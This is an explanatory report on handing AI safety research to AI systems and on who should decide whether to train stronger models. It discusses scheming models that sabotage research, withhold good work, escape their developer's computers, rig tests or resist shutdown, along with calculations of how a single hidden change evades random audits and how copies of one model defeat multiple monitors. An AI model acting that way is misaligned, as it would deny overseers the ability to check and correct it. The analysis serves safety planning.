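# Letting AI do safety research versus letting AI decide: how much to hand over

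## Background: why AI would do safety research, and which decisions surround it

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Until recently, people did all of this work. Several AI companies and research groups now plan to give most of it to AI systems, so that each generation of models helps make the next one safe. Proponents of these plans disagree about who should make the decisions that surround the research. Some want people to read the results and decide whether to build a stronger model. Others would let AI systems make that decision too. The most extreme option is full deference, in which AI systems do virtually all the work on their successors and also make the strategic decisions.

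In 2026, AI systems do much of the research work at leading companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes Claude models that write most of the company's new code and run experiments towards goals that people choose. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division of work between researchers and agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks largely by themselves).

### Alignment, scheming and corrigibility

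An AI system is aligned to the extent that it tends to use its abilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. This is close to the wording in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), which adds that the intentions may be those of a developer, a user or society as a whole, depending on the context. The definition doesn't depend on how capable the system is, so a very capable model can be badly misaligned, and the harm it could do grows with its capability. In the worst case, which the report calls loss of control, AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it.

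Scheming is the kind of misalignment that matters most for plans to use AI for safety research. A scheming AI covertly and strategically pursues aims that its developers did not intend. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes scheming from isolated bad behaviour. For example, a coding model may rig a test to get a better score without having a hidden plan. A scheming AI's plan includes looking harmless, so good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

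The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that a model like this doing research could sabotage the work it produces or withhold good work it is able to do. It could also copy itself out of the developer's computers or manipulate the people it works with.

A corrigible AI obeys the people responsible for it, is honest with them and does not hinder them when they correct it. Anthropic asks for something close to this in its constitution, which describes how it wants Claude to behave. It calls this being "broadly safe" and explains the term as "not undermining appropriate human mechanisms to oversee AI". A model can have either corrigibility or good values without the other. One that sincerely wanted the best for humanity might still resist a shutdown it thought mistaken, and a perfectly corrigible model might give bad advice. Developers want corrigibility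 mainly so that they can still fix a model if its training went wrong in a way they didn't notice at the time.

### Why the work would go to AI at all

The main argument for having AI do safety research is speed. Carlsmith describes two feedback loops, which he first set out in an essay on what he calls "AI for AI safety". In the capabilities loop, AI systems speed up the development of more capable ones. In the safety loop, people safely use capable AI systems to get better at handling the more capable systems that follow. He fears that the capabilities loop will accelerate while safety work still depends on people, who are slow and scarce compared with software that a company can run in thousands of copies.

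Suppose AI makes capability research ten times as fast and doesn't speed up safety research. In six months, the developer would make as much capability progress as it used to make in five years, but do only six months' worth of safety research. The factor of ten is only an illustration, but any factor well above one opens a gap that widens every month.

There is reason to expect the capabilities loop to start first because, as Bowkis and colleagues explain, capability researchers usually have something easy to measure. They train a model, score it on a benchmark (a standard test), adjust the training and repeat. Safety researchers want to know whether a model would do serious harm if it had the chance, but they cannot safely give it that chance. They rely instead on substitutes, such as tests of honesty, attempts to provoke bad behaviour, small models deliberately made to misbehave, and studies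 of a model's internal workings. Somebody then has to judge how much these substitutes reveal about the real danger. No score can settle that question, and experts may reasonably disagree about it.

Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that poor measurement also makes other research, including capability research, harder to automate, so companies have commercial reasons to solve the problem. He doesn't rely heavily on this, because mistakes in other research may do less harm, and when progress is very fast, the solutions may arrive too late to help with safety.

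Carlsmith's argument applies only if making very capable AI safe takes a lot of work and there is little time to do it. If the problem is easy, AI progress is slow, or governments manage a long pause, people could do the research themselves. He thinks it unwise to count on any of these, though he considers restraint in building more capable systems extremely important, alongside automating safety work. He hopes to reach an "alignment MVP", an AI that safely does all the cognitive work of alignment research at least as well as top human experts.

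OpenAI gives a similar reason for wanting an automated researcher, saying it could also be an automated safety researcher. The company adds that it cannot assume progress in safety will keep pace with capabilities. A model that can run safety experiments can very likely run capability experiments too, so building one does not by itself close the gap between safety and capabilities research. Whether the gap closes depends largely on how the developer divides the model's time and computing power between the two.

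How long a developer can delay for safety work depends partly on its lead time, which is how long it has before a less careful rival catches up. A company with a two-year lead can stop to check its systems, but if the lead is only two weeks, a long pause may only change who builds the dangerous system. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* treats lead time as a limited resource with competing uses. A developer can spend months making sure that the first AI systems it relies on are trustworthy, or save that time for those systems to use in making their successors safe. The developer probably won't know how much time the systems will need, so it will have to guess.

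### How one model helps to build and judge the next

In the programme that Bowkis and colleagues sketch, many copies of a developer's present model, Model A, work with human researchers on ways to align Model B, the stronger model the developer might build next. Together they produce a safety assessment, which is an overall judgement of how likely B is to be safe, with the supporting evidence. If the assessment is good enough, the developer deploys B, which joins the workforce that does the same for its successor, Model C. People hand over a larger share of the research in each round. The scheme depends on each model being only a little more capable than the last, because A may then be able to do the extra research needed to align B.

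Bowkis and colleagues express the assessment as a probability that the next model is not scheming. They require it to show low risk and to be calibrated, meaning that if assessors gave a hundred models a 1% chance of scheming, about one of them would turn out to scheme. An assessment that correctly finds a high risk is still useful, because the developer then knows to stop or try something else. Wrongly finding a low risk is far more dangerous than having no assessment, because it encourages the developer to go ahead.

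An assessment can take different forms. Many companies and regulators speak of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. A risk report or a single expert's considered view would also count. Whatever its form, an assessment that finds B carries a 2% risk of catastrophe does not determine whether anyone should accept that risk.

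If B will do safety research in turn, the assessors also need to ask whether anyone will be able to judge that research well enough to produce a calibrated assessment of C. Even if B has no hidden aims, its work might be too hard to check, which would make the assessment of C unreliable.

Part of such a chain already exists. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 ran the later stage of training, which shapes how a model behaves, on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. With only around 2,400 training examples, it produced a model whose alignment scores came close to those of the version Anthropic released. The rules barred the automated researcher from copying good behaviour from itself or from a stronger model, so the improvement had to come from its methods. The scores covered ten known failures, including deception, flattery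 and giving in to users who try to talk a model out of its safeguards. Reducing these failures is useful, but it is much less than judging that a model has no hidden aims.

The first agent in the chain matters most. Bowkis and colleagues state without qualification that the first research agent must not be scheming. Suppose five assessments in a row each have a 95% chance of being right, and their errors are independent. The chance that all five are right is 0.95^5, or about 77%, so even a chain of honest assessors becomes less reliable as it gets longer. If the first agent, A, is scheming, the errors are no longer independent. A can help build a B that shares its aims and supply the evidence that B is safe, and B can do the same for C, so one error at the start may decide everything that follows.

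People also have to vouch for A largely on their own, since no trusted model came before it. But A is the weakest model in the chain, so it is the one they have the best chance of understanding. Redwood Research argues for relying first on AI systems only slightly above the minimum capability for the job, because weaker systems are less likely to scheme and easier to oversee. These systems need not be perfect. The hope resembles an older idea, the "basin of corrigibility", in which an AI that was corrigible enough would help people make it more so, and small flaws would shrink over time. Redwood Research is fairly confident that something like this is real, but uncertain how hard it is to get a model into the basin.

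Even a trustworthy Model A does not guarantee a safe Model B. A and the humans working with it may fail to find a way to align B, but then the developer at least knows there is a problem. Or they may produce a convincing assessment with unnoticed errors, and the developer goes ahead believing that B is safe.

### The running example

This report uses the example of a fictional developer that has Model A and must decide whether to train Model B. All the numbers are invented too. The developer employs 100 human reviewers. Its agents, all copies of Model A, finish 10,000 research tasks a day, each of which would take a skilled person four hours. Its closest rival is six months behind and less careful.

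The agents therefore do 40,000 hours' worth of human work a day. The reviewers, on eight-hour shifts, have 800 hours to check it, or just under five minutes for each four-hour task. If a proper check takes an hour, they can check 800 tasks and must accept the other 9,200 unchecked, unless they use other AI systems to help. Anthropic foresees a similar problem in its own work, where human review becomes the bottleneck if people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

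Many decisions surround those 10,000 tasks. Somebody has to choose the experiments, divide the computing power between safety and capability work, turn the results into a safety assessment, and judge whether the evidence is strong enough to act on. B does not exist yet, so any assessment made before training has to draw on evidence from A and from smaller trial models. The scaling decision is whether to train or deploy the stronger model, and the company faces it before training B and again before deploying it. That decision depends on a question of aims: how much risk is acceptable, for what benefit, and to whom.

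Suppose the agents assess B favourably and recommend that training begin. The company's leaders can still refuse. Refusing would keep B from being built for now and use up some of the six months while the rival carried on. They might refuse because a reviewer had found a flaw in the evidence, because nobody on the staff could follow the evidence, or because they understood the risk and did not want to take it. Which parts of this work may the company let AI do, which decisions may it let AI make, and what does a human refusal still add?

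## Research labour, strategic decisions and trust: three things that can be handed over

The fictional developer can give Model A work to do while the company's leaders keep every decision about Model B. It can also let A make some of those decisions, or come to depend on A's good behaviour without anyone having chosen to. "Hand-off", a term Carlsmith also uses, can mean any of these, so people arguing about it may have different meanings in mind.

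Research labour is the safety research that AI systems do, such as running experiments, writing code, analysing data and writing up results, whoever sets its aims. A strategic decision is a choice about the course of AI development, above all whether, when and how to train or deploy a stronger model. The two can overlap, because research labour is defined by the activity and a strategic decision by what it affects. For example, an agent that picks the next experiment is doing research, but its choice may also determine what the leaders will know about B when they have to decide.

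### Seven tasks between an experiment and a decision

The developer could give each of the following tasks to people, give it to A, or split it between them.

1. Run a specified experiment. A researcher writes down the question, the model to test and the measure. A writes the code, starts the runs, repairs whatever breaks and returns the numbers. AI systems already do the routine version well. CORE-Bench is a test in which a model reruns the code behind a published paper and confirms the results, and Anthropic reports that success on it rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to about as high as the test can measure fifteen months later.

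2. Design experiments. The researcher wants to know whether small trial models behave differently when they believe nobody is watching. A proposes how to create that belief, what to compare it with and how many runs to do, and the researcher accepts or changes the design. A mistake at this point can produce clean numbers that answer the wrong question.

3. Choose research directions and divide compute. The head of research decides that the next three months should go to detecting hidden aims rather than reducing flattery, and how many chips each project gets. A might draft this plan for her. It might also move agents and chips between projects by itself every night as results come in.

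4. Turn results into a safety assessment. Somebody has to weigh thousands of results, some of them in conflict. A can draft the assessment, and people can rewrite it, ask for missing evidence or write a rival one. At 10,000 tasks a day they will probably need A's help even to choose which results to read.

5. Recommend whether to scale. A, or a human safety team, advises the leaders to train B now, wait two months or drop the idea. Unlike the assessment, the recommendation takes a view on which risks are worth taking.

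6. Decide whether to scale. If people do this, the leaders accept or refuse. If A does it, A has the authority to begin training, and the leaders may hear of it before or afterwards.

7. Set the aims and values the decision serves. People can ask A for arguments about how much risk is acceptable and still settle the question themselves. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, would let AI do part of this too. He wants to give most high-stakes decisions to AI systems whose values shift as they reflect, provided that they are aligned, coherent and well tested.

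A company doesn't have to hand these over in order. It could ask A for a recommendation on B while people still choose every research direction. Redwood Research allows for such mixtures, which it calls partial deference. The company relies on AI in some domains that are hard to check, and people still do the work in others.

### Degrees of automation

"AI does it" and "people do it" are also too coarse for any single task. Engineers faced this problem long before language models. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how operators on the surface control underwater vehicles that search the seabed and pick things up. The operators supervised a computer that did some of the steering and gripping. This work produced a scale with ten levels of automation. A later textbook, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, explains that Sheridan and Verplank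 wanted to counter the popular idea that a system is either automated or not.

*Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, includes a version of the scale. The table lists that version's levels from least to most automated, with the start of B's training as the action.

| Level | What the system does | At the start of B's training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The leaders work out the options and choose |
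| 2 | Offers every option | A lists all the courses open to the company |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | A shortlists three training plans |
| 4 | Suggests one option | A recommends starting on 1 March |
| 5 | Acts if a person approves | A starts training once the leaders agree |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | A starts in 72 hours unless the leaders object |
| 7 | Acts, then informs people | A starts and reports that it has |
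| 8 | Acts, and informs people only if they ask | The leaders learn of the run if they enquire |
| 9 | Acts, and informs people only if it sees a need | A judges whether the leaders should know |
| 10 | Acts with no human involvement | The leaders play no part |

For tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, the FAA recommends that automation go no further than suggesting a preferred option, which is level 4. Training B is about as uncertain and risky as a company's decisions get. Under this rule, A could recommend a start date, but the leaders would decide and human engineers would start the run. At level 5, A would still wait for the leaders to agree, but it would have access to the controls, so the company would be relying on A to wait.

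A single scale for the whole process still hides differences between its parts. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided a system's work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree. In the running example, A might gather and analyse nearly all the evidence about B, while people choose whether to train B and human engineers start the run. The company could then truthfully say that people make the decision, even though almost everything those people know about B came from A.

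None of the four functions covers setting the aims, the last of the seven tasks. That omission makes sense for an underwater vehicle, whose operator already knows the job is to recover a lost object, but less so for a scaling decision, where people may disagree about what the decision is meant to achieve.

The FAA has separate rules for automating information, and under one of them a system should indicate when its data are incomplete, missing, uncertain or invalid. A safety assessment that followed this rule would list the experiments that failed and the ones nobody ran. That list would help the leaders if A were honest but fallible, though they couldn't rely on A to report the gaps that mattered if it were scheming.

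The scale is better for describing an arrangement than for predicting how well it will work. *Modeling Human–System Interaction* records the complaint that the levels gave designers no guidance, though Sheridan and Verplank never meant them to. The human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning accept a more serious criticism, that existing models of this kind may not describe how operators of complex systems behave, so the models' predictions don't match real-life observations. Knowing that the company's leaders are at level 5 is therefore not enough to predict how carefully they'll read before they approve.

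### Acting on approval and acting unless vetoed

At levels 5 and 6 a person can stop the system, but the levels differ in what happens if nobody responds. At level 5 the system needs approval, so it does nothing, whereas at level 6 it goes ahead unless somebody vetoes the action in time.

The developer's reviewers can properly check 800 of the 10,000 tasks that A's agents finish each day. Suppose that one task in a hundred, or 100 a day, contains a harmful mistake, and that a proper check always finds it. The reviewers will then find and stop about eight harmful results a day. If A needs a reviewer's approval before using a result, the other 92 wait in a queue with about 9,100 good results. If A may instead use any result that nobody has vetoed by the evening, those 92 take effect.

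A shortage of reviewers causes delay under an approval rule and lets mistakes go unreviewed under a veto rule. The delay matters because the approval queue grows by 9,200 tasks a day and the company has only six months' lead over its rival. Making A wait makes little sense for minor, reversible work, such as tidying a data file. The company could require approval for anything that touches B's training code and let A proceed with the rest unless someone objects.

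The difference is much larger for the scaling decision. Suppose A's assessment of B draws on 60 days of work, or 600,000 tasks, and A will start training B in 72 hours unless the leaders object. In that time the reviewers can check 2,400 tasks, or 0.4% of the total. Under an approval rule, the leaders could say that three days wasn't enough, and B would stay untrained. Under a veto rule, they could object for the same reason, but someone would have to be willing to halt a launch without having found a flaw. The veto rule therefore shifts the burden from A's side, which would otherwise have to persuade the leaders that training is safe, to people, who must find a reason to stop before the deadline.

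### Where research becomes strategy

As a rough test, a choice is strategic if a different answer would have changed whether, when or how the company trains B. Research choices that look ordinary can easily meet this test, as the following three examples show.

Suppose that B needs 420 units of computing power for capability work before its training can start, and that the developer has 100 units a month. If 70 go to capability work and 30 to safety work, B is ready to train in six months, and the safety projects have used 180 units by then. Now suppose that A, which manages the computing cluster, changes the split to 84 and 16. B is ready in five months, and the safety projects have used 80 units. A change that looks routine has brought B forward by a month and cut the safety work done before its training by more than half, and the leaders haven't yet discussed B. Moving chips from one honesty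 test to another would be much less likely to have such an effect.

Interpreting an ambiguous result can matter just as much. Suppose that in 200 runs, a trial model hides a mistake three times when it seems that nobody is watching. The instructions may have been confusing, or the model may have learned to conceal things. Suppose also that the assessors had put the chance that B would be a schemer at 1%. If they think the result is equally likely from a schemer and a non-schemer, their estimate stays at 1%. If they think it is five times as likely from a schemer, Bayes' rule turns odds of 1 to 99 into 5 to 99, a probability of about 4.8%. If the leaders have promised to refuse above 2%, their decision depends on that factor of five, which nobody measured, so whoever judged it, a person or A, has come close to making the scaling decision.

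The promise to refuse above 2% leaves open who chose 2%. A threshold usually combines a finding with a preference. The developer might resolve to pause if trial models get sabotage past its monitors in more than 10% of attempts. Working out what a 10% rate implies for the risk of catastrophe is research, which A may do better than people can, but how much of that risk to accept is a question of aims. A technical document may give only the 10% figure, without stating the risk tolerance it implies. If A proposes the figure and the leaders adopt it without asking about that tolerance, A has done part of the last task on the list. A threshold can also make the scaling decision in advance. If the leaders have already committed to training B whenever the rate is below 10%, they have nothing left to decide when the result is 4%.

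These cases fall mostly under tasks 3 and 4, choosing directions and writing the safety assessment. Both produce ordinary research documents, a plan and a report, but their effect is strategic, because the plan determines what evidence will exist and the report determines which of it the leaders see.

Suppose A plans three months of work on reducing flattery and none on detecting hidden aims. When the leaders meet to decide on B, they have no evidence about scheming. They can go ahead anyway, or give up half of their remaining lead to get the evidence. The decision is still theirs, but A's earlier choice has made it harder to wait. The leaders may also read a twenty-page assessment instead of reviewing 600,000 tasks, and whoever wrote it chose what to leave out. A plan to keep strategic decisions with people therefore has to specify who does tasks 3 and 4.

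Whether a decision is strategic is better treated as a matter of degree, depending on how far it can move the scaling decision and how likely somebody else is to notice and correct it. Even running a specified experiment can have strategic effects, because a single falsified number can change an assessment, but the term would be useless if it covered every step towards B. A wrong number often shows up when somebody repeats the experiment, but an experiment that nobody proposed can't be checked this way.

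### Trust-handoff and decision-handoff

*Types of Handoff to AIs* (Kokotajlo, 2026), a draft posted for comment in March 2026, separates the question of who decides from the question of how much damage A could do if it wanted to. Daniel Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, and several of his examples come from *AI 2027*, the group's fictional scenario of the coming years.

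Trust-handoff means putting AI systems in a position to do grave harm if they chose, and relying on them not to. Decision-handoff means letting AI systems make decisions, either formally or in practice, as when a person still has to approve but approves whatever the AI recommends.

His small examples come from his own programming. He made a small trust-handoff when he used Claude Code, a coding assistant, to write most of a codebase. Anthropic's security tests indicated that the model could have planted weaknesses he wouldn't notice, but he thought it probably wouldn't. He later made a small decision-handoff when he also stopped deciding how to organise the files or manage the interface. He gave the assistant a general goal and accepted its suggestions unless he could see within two seconds that they were absurd.

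The large examples have the same structure. In September 2027 of the scenario, the fictional company OpenBrain has handed over an enormous amount of trust to its AI system Agent-4, but not yet the large decisions. Many thousands of copies of Agent-4 are running. It is better than people at all coding and computer security tasks, and it has been heavily involved in securing the network it runs on. It also advises the company's leaders on strategy and is now designing and aligning its own successor, Agent-5. Agent-4 appears loyal, but if it isn't, it and its descendants could plausibly end up controlling the world. Human executives and politicians still debate what to do and issue orders, and the systems obey.

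The example of a large handoff of decisions comes from July 2028, in a branch of the story where things go better. Safer-4, a group of superintelligent systems, follows a written specification that requires it to obey a human Oversight Committee. Safer-4 negotiates a complicated treaty with its Chinese counterpart and puts the treaty into effect. The committee still has all its formal powers, but it doesn't object. Whenever members objected in the past, Safer-4 patiently explained why they were wrong, and they came to agree and felt they had only wasted time.

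Kokotajlo compares this to a child king whose Grand Vizier runs the kingdom. The king's word is still law, but anyone who wants to predict whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour should study the vizier. By the same test, if an outsider to the running example could predict the choice about B from A's views alone, A is making the decision, whatever the company's rules are. One commenter proposed the name "epistemic handoff" for a related case, in which a leader makes up his own mind, but from briefings that AI wrote.

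#### Why honesty isn't enough to hand over decisions

Kokotajlo argues that a trustworthy AI is not necessarily one that people can safely leave in charge. He asks readers to imagine a nonprofit board that needs a chief executive. Some candidates would lie to the board, push out rivals and make themselves impossible to dismiss. Suppose the board finds one who would never do any of that and would obey every order. That candidate may still have different values from the board or be more willing to take risks, and could lead the organisation in a direction the board never wanted.

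In the running example, suppose A estimates a 3% risk of catastrophe from B but recommends training it, because A gives great weight to the diseases B might help to cure. Given the same estimate, the leaders would have refused. A hasn't lied and would stop if they told it to, but if they have stopped paying attention, the company will train B because of a judgement they don't share. Evidence that A is honest and obedient helps the leaders decide whether to trust it with dangerous work, but to let it make the scaling decision, they also need evidence about its judgement and values.

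As a first approximation, Kokotajlo thinks people should hand over trust only to AI systems that deserve it. He allows exceptions when the alternatives are worse, as in an arms race close to war, where AI systems might manage diplomacy and research better than people. Another reason to hand over trust is to enforce agreements, since two states that don't trust each other's governments might both trust suitably trained AI systems to keep a treaty. He expects most companies to hand over trust too early and decisions too late.

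He considers decision-handoff the more intense of the two and expects it to come somewhat after trust-handoff, possibly much later. In principle the order could be reversed, with AI systems making all the important decisions while other AI systems and human monitors watched them closely enough to prevent a takeover, but he finds that hard to imagine. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research commented that what he calls "full deference" is roughly 100% decision-handoff on safety at an AI company.

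Taking up Kokotajlo's distinction, *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* argues that AI systems might hand decisions back to people, for instance because they can't make themselves trustworthy at the next level of capability. It concludes that people should keep their own decision-making institutions in the meantime. A company that had let its human safety team go would have nobody to take back the decision about B.

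The table places the running example in each of the four combinations.

| | The leaders make the strategic decisions | A makes them, formally or in practice |
|---|---|---|
| **A could not do grave harm if it tried** | A runs specified experiments on isolated machines. People check every result that could affect B, and the leaders decide whether to train it. | A chooses the research directions and the date for training B, and the leaders nod. Independent monitors and locked controls would stop A from sabotaging B or escaping. |
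| **A could do grave harm if it tried** | A writes B's training code and most of the evidence about B, and people read a small part of it. The leaders debate the scaling decision and sometimes refuse. | A does nearly all the work, concludes that B is safe and starts training it. The leaders sign because they always have. |

### How handing over labour can hand over trust

A company could drift into the lower left cell while believing that it had handed over only labour. Suppose it adopts a strict rule that A may design and run experiments and write code, while people do everything else on the list, including the assessment and the scaling decision. The company would call this a labour-only plan.

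A's agents still finish 10,000 tasks a day, and the reviewers still check 800. Suppose A were scheming and hid sabotage in ten tasks a day. If the reviewers chose tasks at random and always recognised sabotage, they would have about a 43% chance (0.92^10) of missing all ten on a given day. After a week, with 70 sabotaged tasks, the chance of having missed every one would be about 0.3%, so random checks are quite good at exposing an AI that misbehaves often.

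A patient schemer would need only one well-placed change, perhaps in the code that trains B or in the test for hidden aims. The task containing that change has a 92% chance of not being picked for a random check, and the change has a 96% chance of going undetected if reviewers recognise only half of well-hidden sabotage. If the change could give B the wrong aims, the company is trusting A not to make it, even though A has made no strategic decisions.

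The company can reduce this dependence without checking everything by sending its reviewers to the tasks where one bad change would matter most and leaving routine summaries unread. If 500 tasks a day involve B's training code or the tests for scheming, the reviewers have time for all of them. The number of unread tasks is therefore a poor measure of trust. The harm the unread tasks could do matters more, as does whether reviewers can recognise sabotage in the tasks they read.

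Commercial pressure works against careful checking. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has already become the constraint at Anthropic, which calls this a textbook case of Amdahl's law. Under that law, if a share p of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast. Suppose checking takes a fifth of the time in a research project and AI does the other four fifths a hundred times as fast. The whole project then goes only 4.8 times as fast, and however good the AI gets, it can never go more than five times as fast until someone speeds up the checking. The obvious ways to do that are to check less or to have AI check, and each may require more trust.

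A company whose AI writes most of its code has made a large trust-handoff only if the AI is also capable of grave harm. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post pointed out that Anthropic had judged Claude Opus 4.6 unlikely to manage significant subtle sabotage without it often becoming obvious. If that was right, Anthropic was relying on the model's limits as well as its good intentions. Anthropic has since developed stronger models, and each one needs a new judgement.

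### Are the terms too slippery?

One commenter found both terms slippery, especially trust-handoff. Kokotajlo had written that people might ideally avoid trust-handoff for ever by having AI systems act as watchdogs over one another. But he had also described trust-handoff as a spectrum, whose far end was a world where AI systems from different companies monitor each other and only a conspiracy of all of them could disempower people. The commenter couldn't see how that world differed from the watchdog arrangement that was supposed to prevent trust-handoff.

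He then turned to ordinary firms. A company's employees could destroy it if they all decided to, and the board and shareholders spend fairly little time overseeing them. Nobody would naturally call this handing over trust to the employees, because they have strong incentives not to destroy the company. Similarly, a country's workers could expropriate its shareholders if they all acted together. If "handing over trust" covers these cases too, it covers nearly every arrangement in which some people depend on others.

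He worried that this vagueness could let people switch claims mid-argument, perhaps without noticing. Someone might claim that a very risky handoff to AI is inevitable and, when challenged, fall back on the much weaker claim that AI systems running the economy could take over if they all suddenly coordinated. And unless people agree where trust-handoff begins, nobody can show that a prediction about its date was wrong.

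He suggested measuring the opposite: how much oversight people have over AI systems, how carefully they have designed the checks and balances, and whether power is concentrated in one AI or spread among several that compete. This is closer to how people discuss human institutions. A board may be tempted not to interfere with a brilliant chief executive, and a country may be tempted to remove checks on its government in exchange for efficiency.

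Kokotajlo replied that the comparison with workers and shareholders had left him somewhat dissatisfied with his own proposal, and he asked for better terms. He agreed that it would be nice if the concepts were easier to measure, but he didn't accept that they were unfalsifiable. He wanted some such distinction because, when he objects that a company plans to hand over to AI as soon as possible, he expects people to reply that the AI will stay in its datacentre and humans will make all the important decisions. He could then answer that the company plans to hand over trust as soon as possible, which is compatible with everything they've said.

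The commenter's measures seem the better guide for a company that wants to know where it stands, since they can take many values and the company can track them from month to month. "Trust-handoff" is still a useful name for the worry those measures are meant to address. But the comparison with employees is weaker for Model A than for a normal firm. Employees have different interests, and anyone plotting to ruin the company would have to recruit them one by one, risking exposure each time. Model A's agents are copies of one model, so if it has a hidden aim, all of them may have it from the start.

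This also affects how much protection extra monitors provide. Suppose the developer has five monitors watching A's work, each with a 10% chance of secretly working against the developer. If the monitors are independent, the chance that all five are doing so is 0.1^5, or one in 100,000. If they are five copies of the same model and share its aims, the chance is still 10%.

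## Plans in which AI does the research and people decide

Plans to have AI do safety research while people stay in charge predate any model able to do the work. In March 2022 Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed a "minimal viable product" for alignment on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. He meant an AI system aligned just well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable ones. He thought people might never solve the whole alignment problem alone, but could perhaps solve this smaller one and let the AI help with the rest.

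Leike's proposal left people to judge ideas. They didn't need fundamentally new ideas of their own, but they had to recognise a good one when a model produced it, possibly with help from AI they trusted. He considered this realistic because judging an idea is often easier than having one. A researcher could read a hundred suggestions from a model and keep the best. Leike argued that if people turned out to be bad at judging, research without AI would suffer too, because nobody would know which human proposals to adopt.

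### Superalignment

OpenAI turned the idea into a programme in July 2023, when *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team led by Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to try to work out within four years how to align superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The team would first build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then run it on a vast scale. To find out whether this researcher was aligned, the team planned to automate the search for bad behaviour and suspicious internal workings. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its tests caught them.

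Leike described how people and AI would divide the work in a podcast interview, *24 – Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023). He expected AI to take over one type of task after another, rather than replace employees one by one, until it did 99% or 99.9% of the tasks. By Amdahl's law, the speed-up could be at most a hundredfold if people still did 1% of the work, and a thousandfold if they did 0.1%. The plan is therefore fast only if people do very little. Leike still wanted some people "in the loop" after they could no longer really understand everything the AI systems were doing. They would try to understand at a high level what the systems were trying to achieve, which is much less than being able to check the work.

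Leike hoped to get all this from AI systems without long-term goals. People would hand out small tasks, such as coding an experiment or suggesting what to try after a finished paper, and then combine the answers. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, objected that anyone deciding what to try next needs to have the whole project in mind. Leike replied that people could put the broad aim in the instructions and train the model on whether each direction it suggested looked better to them than their own ideas, without waiting years to see how it turned out. A model trained this way might be less capable than one trained on final results, but Leike could accept that because an automated researcher doesn't have to compete in a market. Because this method rewards the model for directions that look good to people, it will also teach the model whatever mistakes people make about which directions are good,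 a risk he and Filan weren't discussing at that point.

The team lasted about ten months. Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reported OpenAI's explanation that it was integrating the team's work more deeply with its other research. Leike said on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". By August at least eight more researchers had left, according to Fortune (2024). One of them, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, later co-wrote one of Anthropic's studies of automated researchers, so the research programme continued after the team ended. But the arrangement at OpenAI ended long before AI was doing 99% of the work. A plan in which people judge the AI's work also needs a company that keeps employing those people and gives them time to do it.

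### Carlsmith's argument for building an alignment MVP first

Leike's alignment MVP only had to speed up the research, but in Carlsmith's 2025 essay it has to match the best human experts. Carlsmith compares two routes to an aligned superintelligence. People either do all the necessary research themselves, or build an MVP and finish the research with its help. The argument for building the MVP has four steps.

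1. An aligned superintelligence could safely do alignment research at expert level, so it would itself be an alignment MVP. Weaker systems could probably qualify too, and Carlsmith assumes that they are no harder to make safe. Building an MVP is therefore no harder than building an aligned superintelligence.
2. If people could build an aligned superintelligence unaided, they could also build an MVP.
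3. Once they had the MVP, they would have more good research labour than before, so they could still finish the job.
4. The reverse doesn't follow. People might be able to build an MVP but never manage an aligned superintelligence without one.

These steps concern what is possible and don't establish that the MVP saves time. Carlsmith grants that building an AI helper isn't always the efficient way to do a job, such as folding the laundry. Suppose that aligning a superintelligence would take a human team ten years and that an MVP works ten times as fast. If the team has the MVP after five years, the other half of the work takes six months. If the team needs nine years to build the MVP, it saves less than one year. Carlsmith expects the MVP to come early enough to help a great deal, because superintelligence would bring difficulties of its own. He acknowledges that someone could instead think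 nearly all the difficulty lies in getting to the MVP.

Both routes might fail. People may not be clever enough to build an MVP, or an MVP may not be clever enough to finish. In that case, the options Carlsmith sees are never building superintelligence or enhancing human researchers, for instance by running detailed emulations of human brains on computers. Automated research would still provide useful evidence that people were in this situation and needed to stop.

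### Working without "hand-off"

Carlsmith uses "hand-off" to mean that people no longer play a meaningful role in keeping automated alignment research safe or good. An alignment MVP doesn't imply a hand-off, because its safety may depend partly on human supervision. He thinks that could in principle remain true even of AI researchers well above human level.

Supervision doesn't have to slow the research either, because AI systems could keep working while people evaluate the results as they appear and step in only when they find a problem. In the running example, Model A's agents would build on each other's results straight away, and the human reviewers would withdraw any that turned out to be wrong. This suits experiments on small, isolated models, because the company can throw away a bad result and whatever depended on it. It is less suitable for changes to Model B's training code, which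 may cause damage before anyone reads them. Carlsmith adds in a note that people have to find the problems before it is "too late".

Relying on supervision conflicts somewhat with wanting enormous speed. If research becomes a hundred times as fast and the company hires no more reviewers, each result gets a hundredth as much human attention. Carlsmith accepts that companies will have to weigh small gains in safety against losses in competitiveness, and he leaves open how large a role people should keep in practice.

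His definition also covers only the research. A company could have people check every experiment, which avoids hand-off in his sense, but let A decide when to train B. It could also stop checking the research but still require its leaders to approve each new model. Who makes the scaling decision is therefore a separate question from whether a plan avoids hand-off.

### Three kinds of research, and which to automate first

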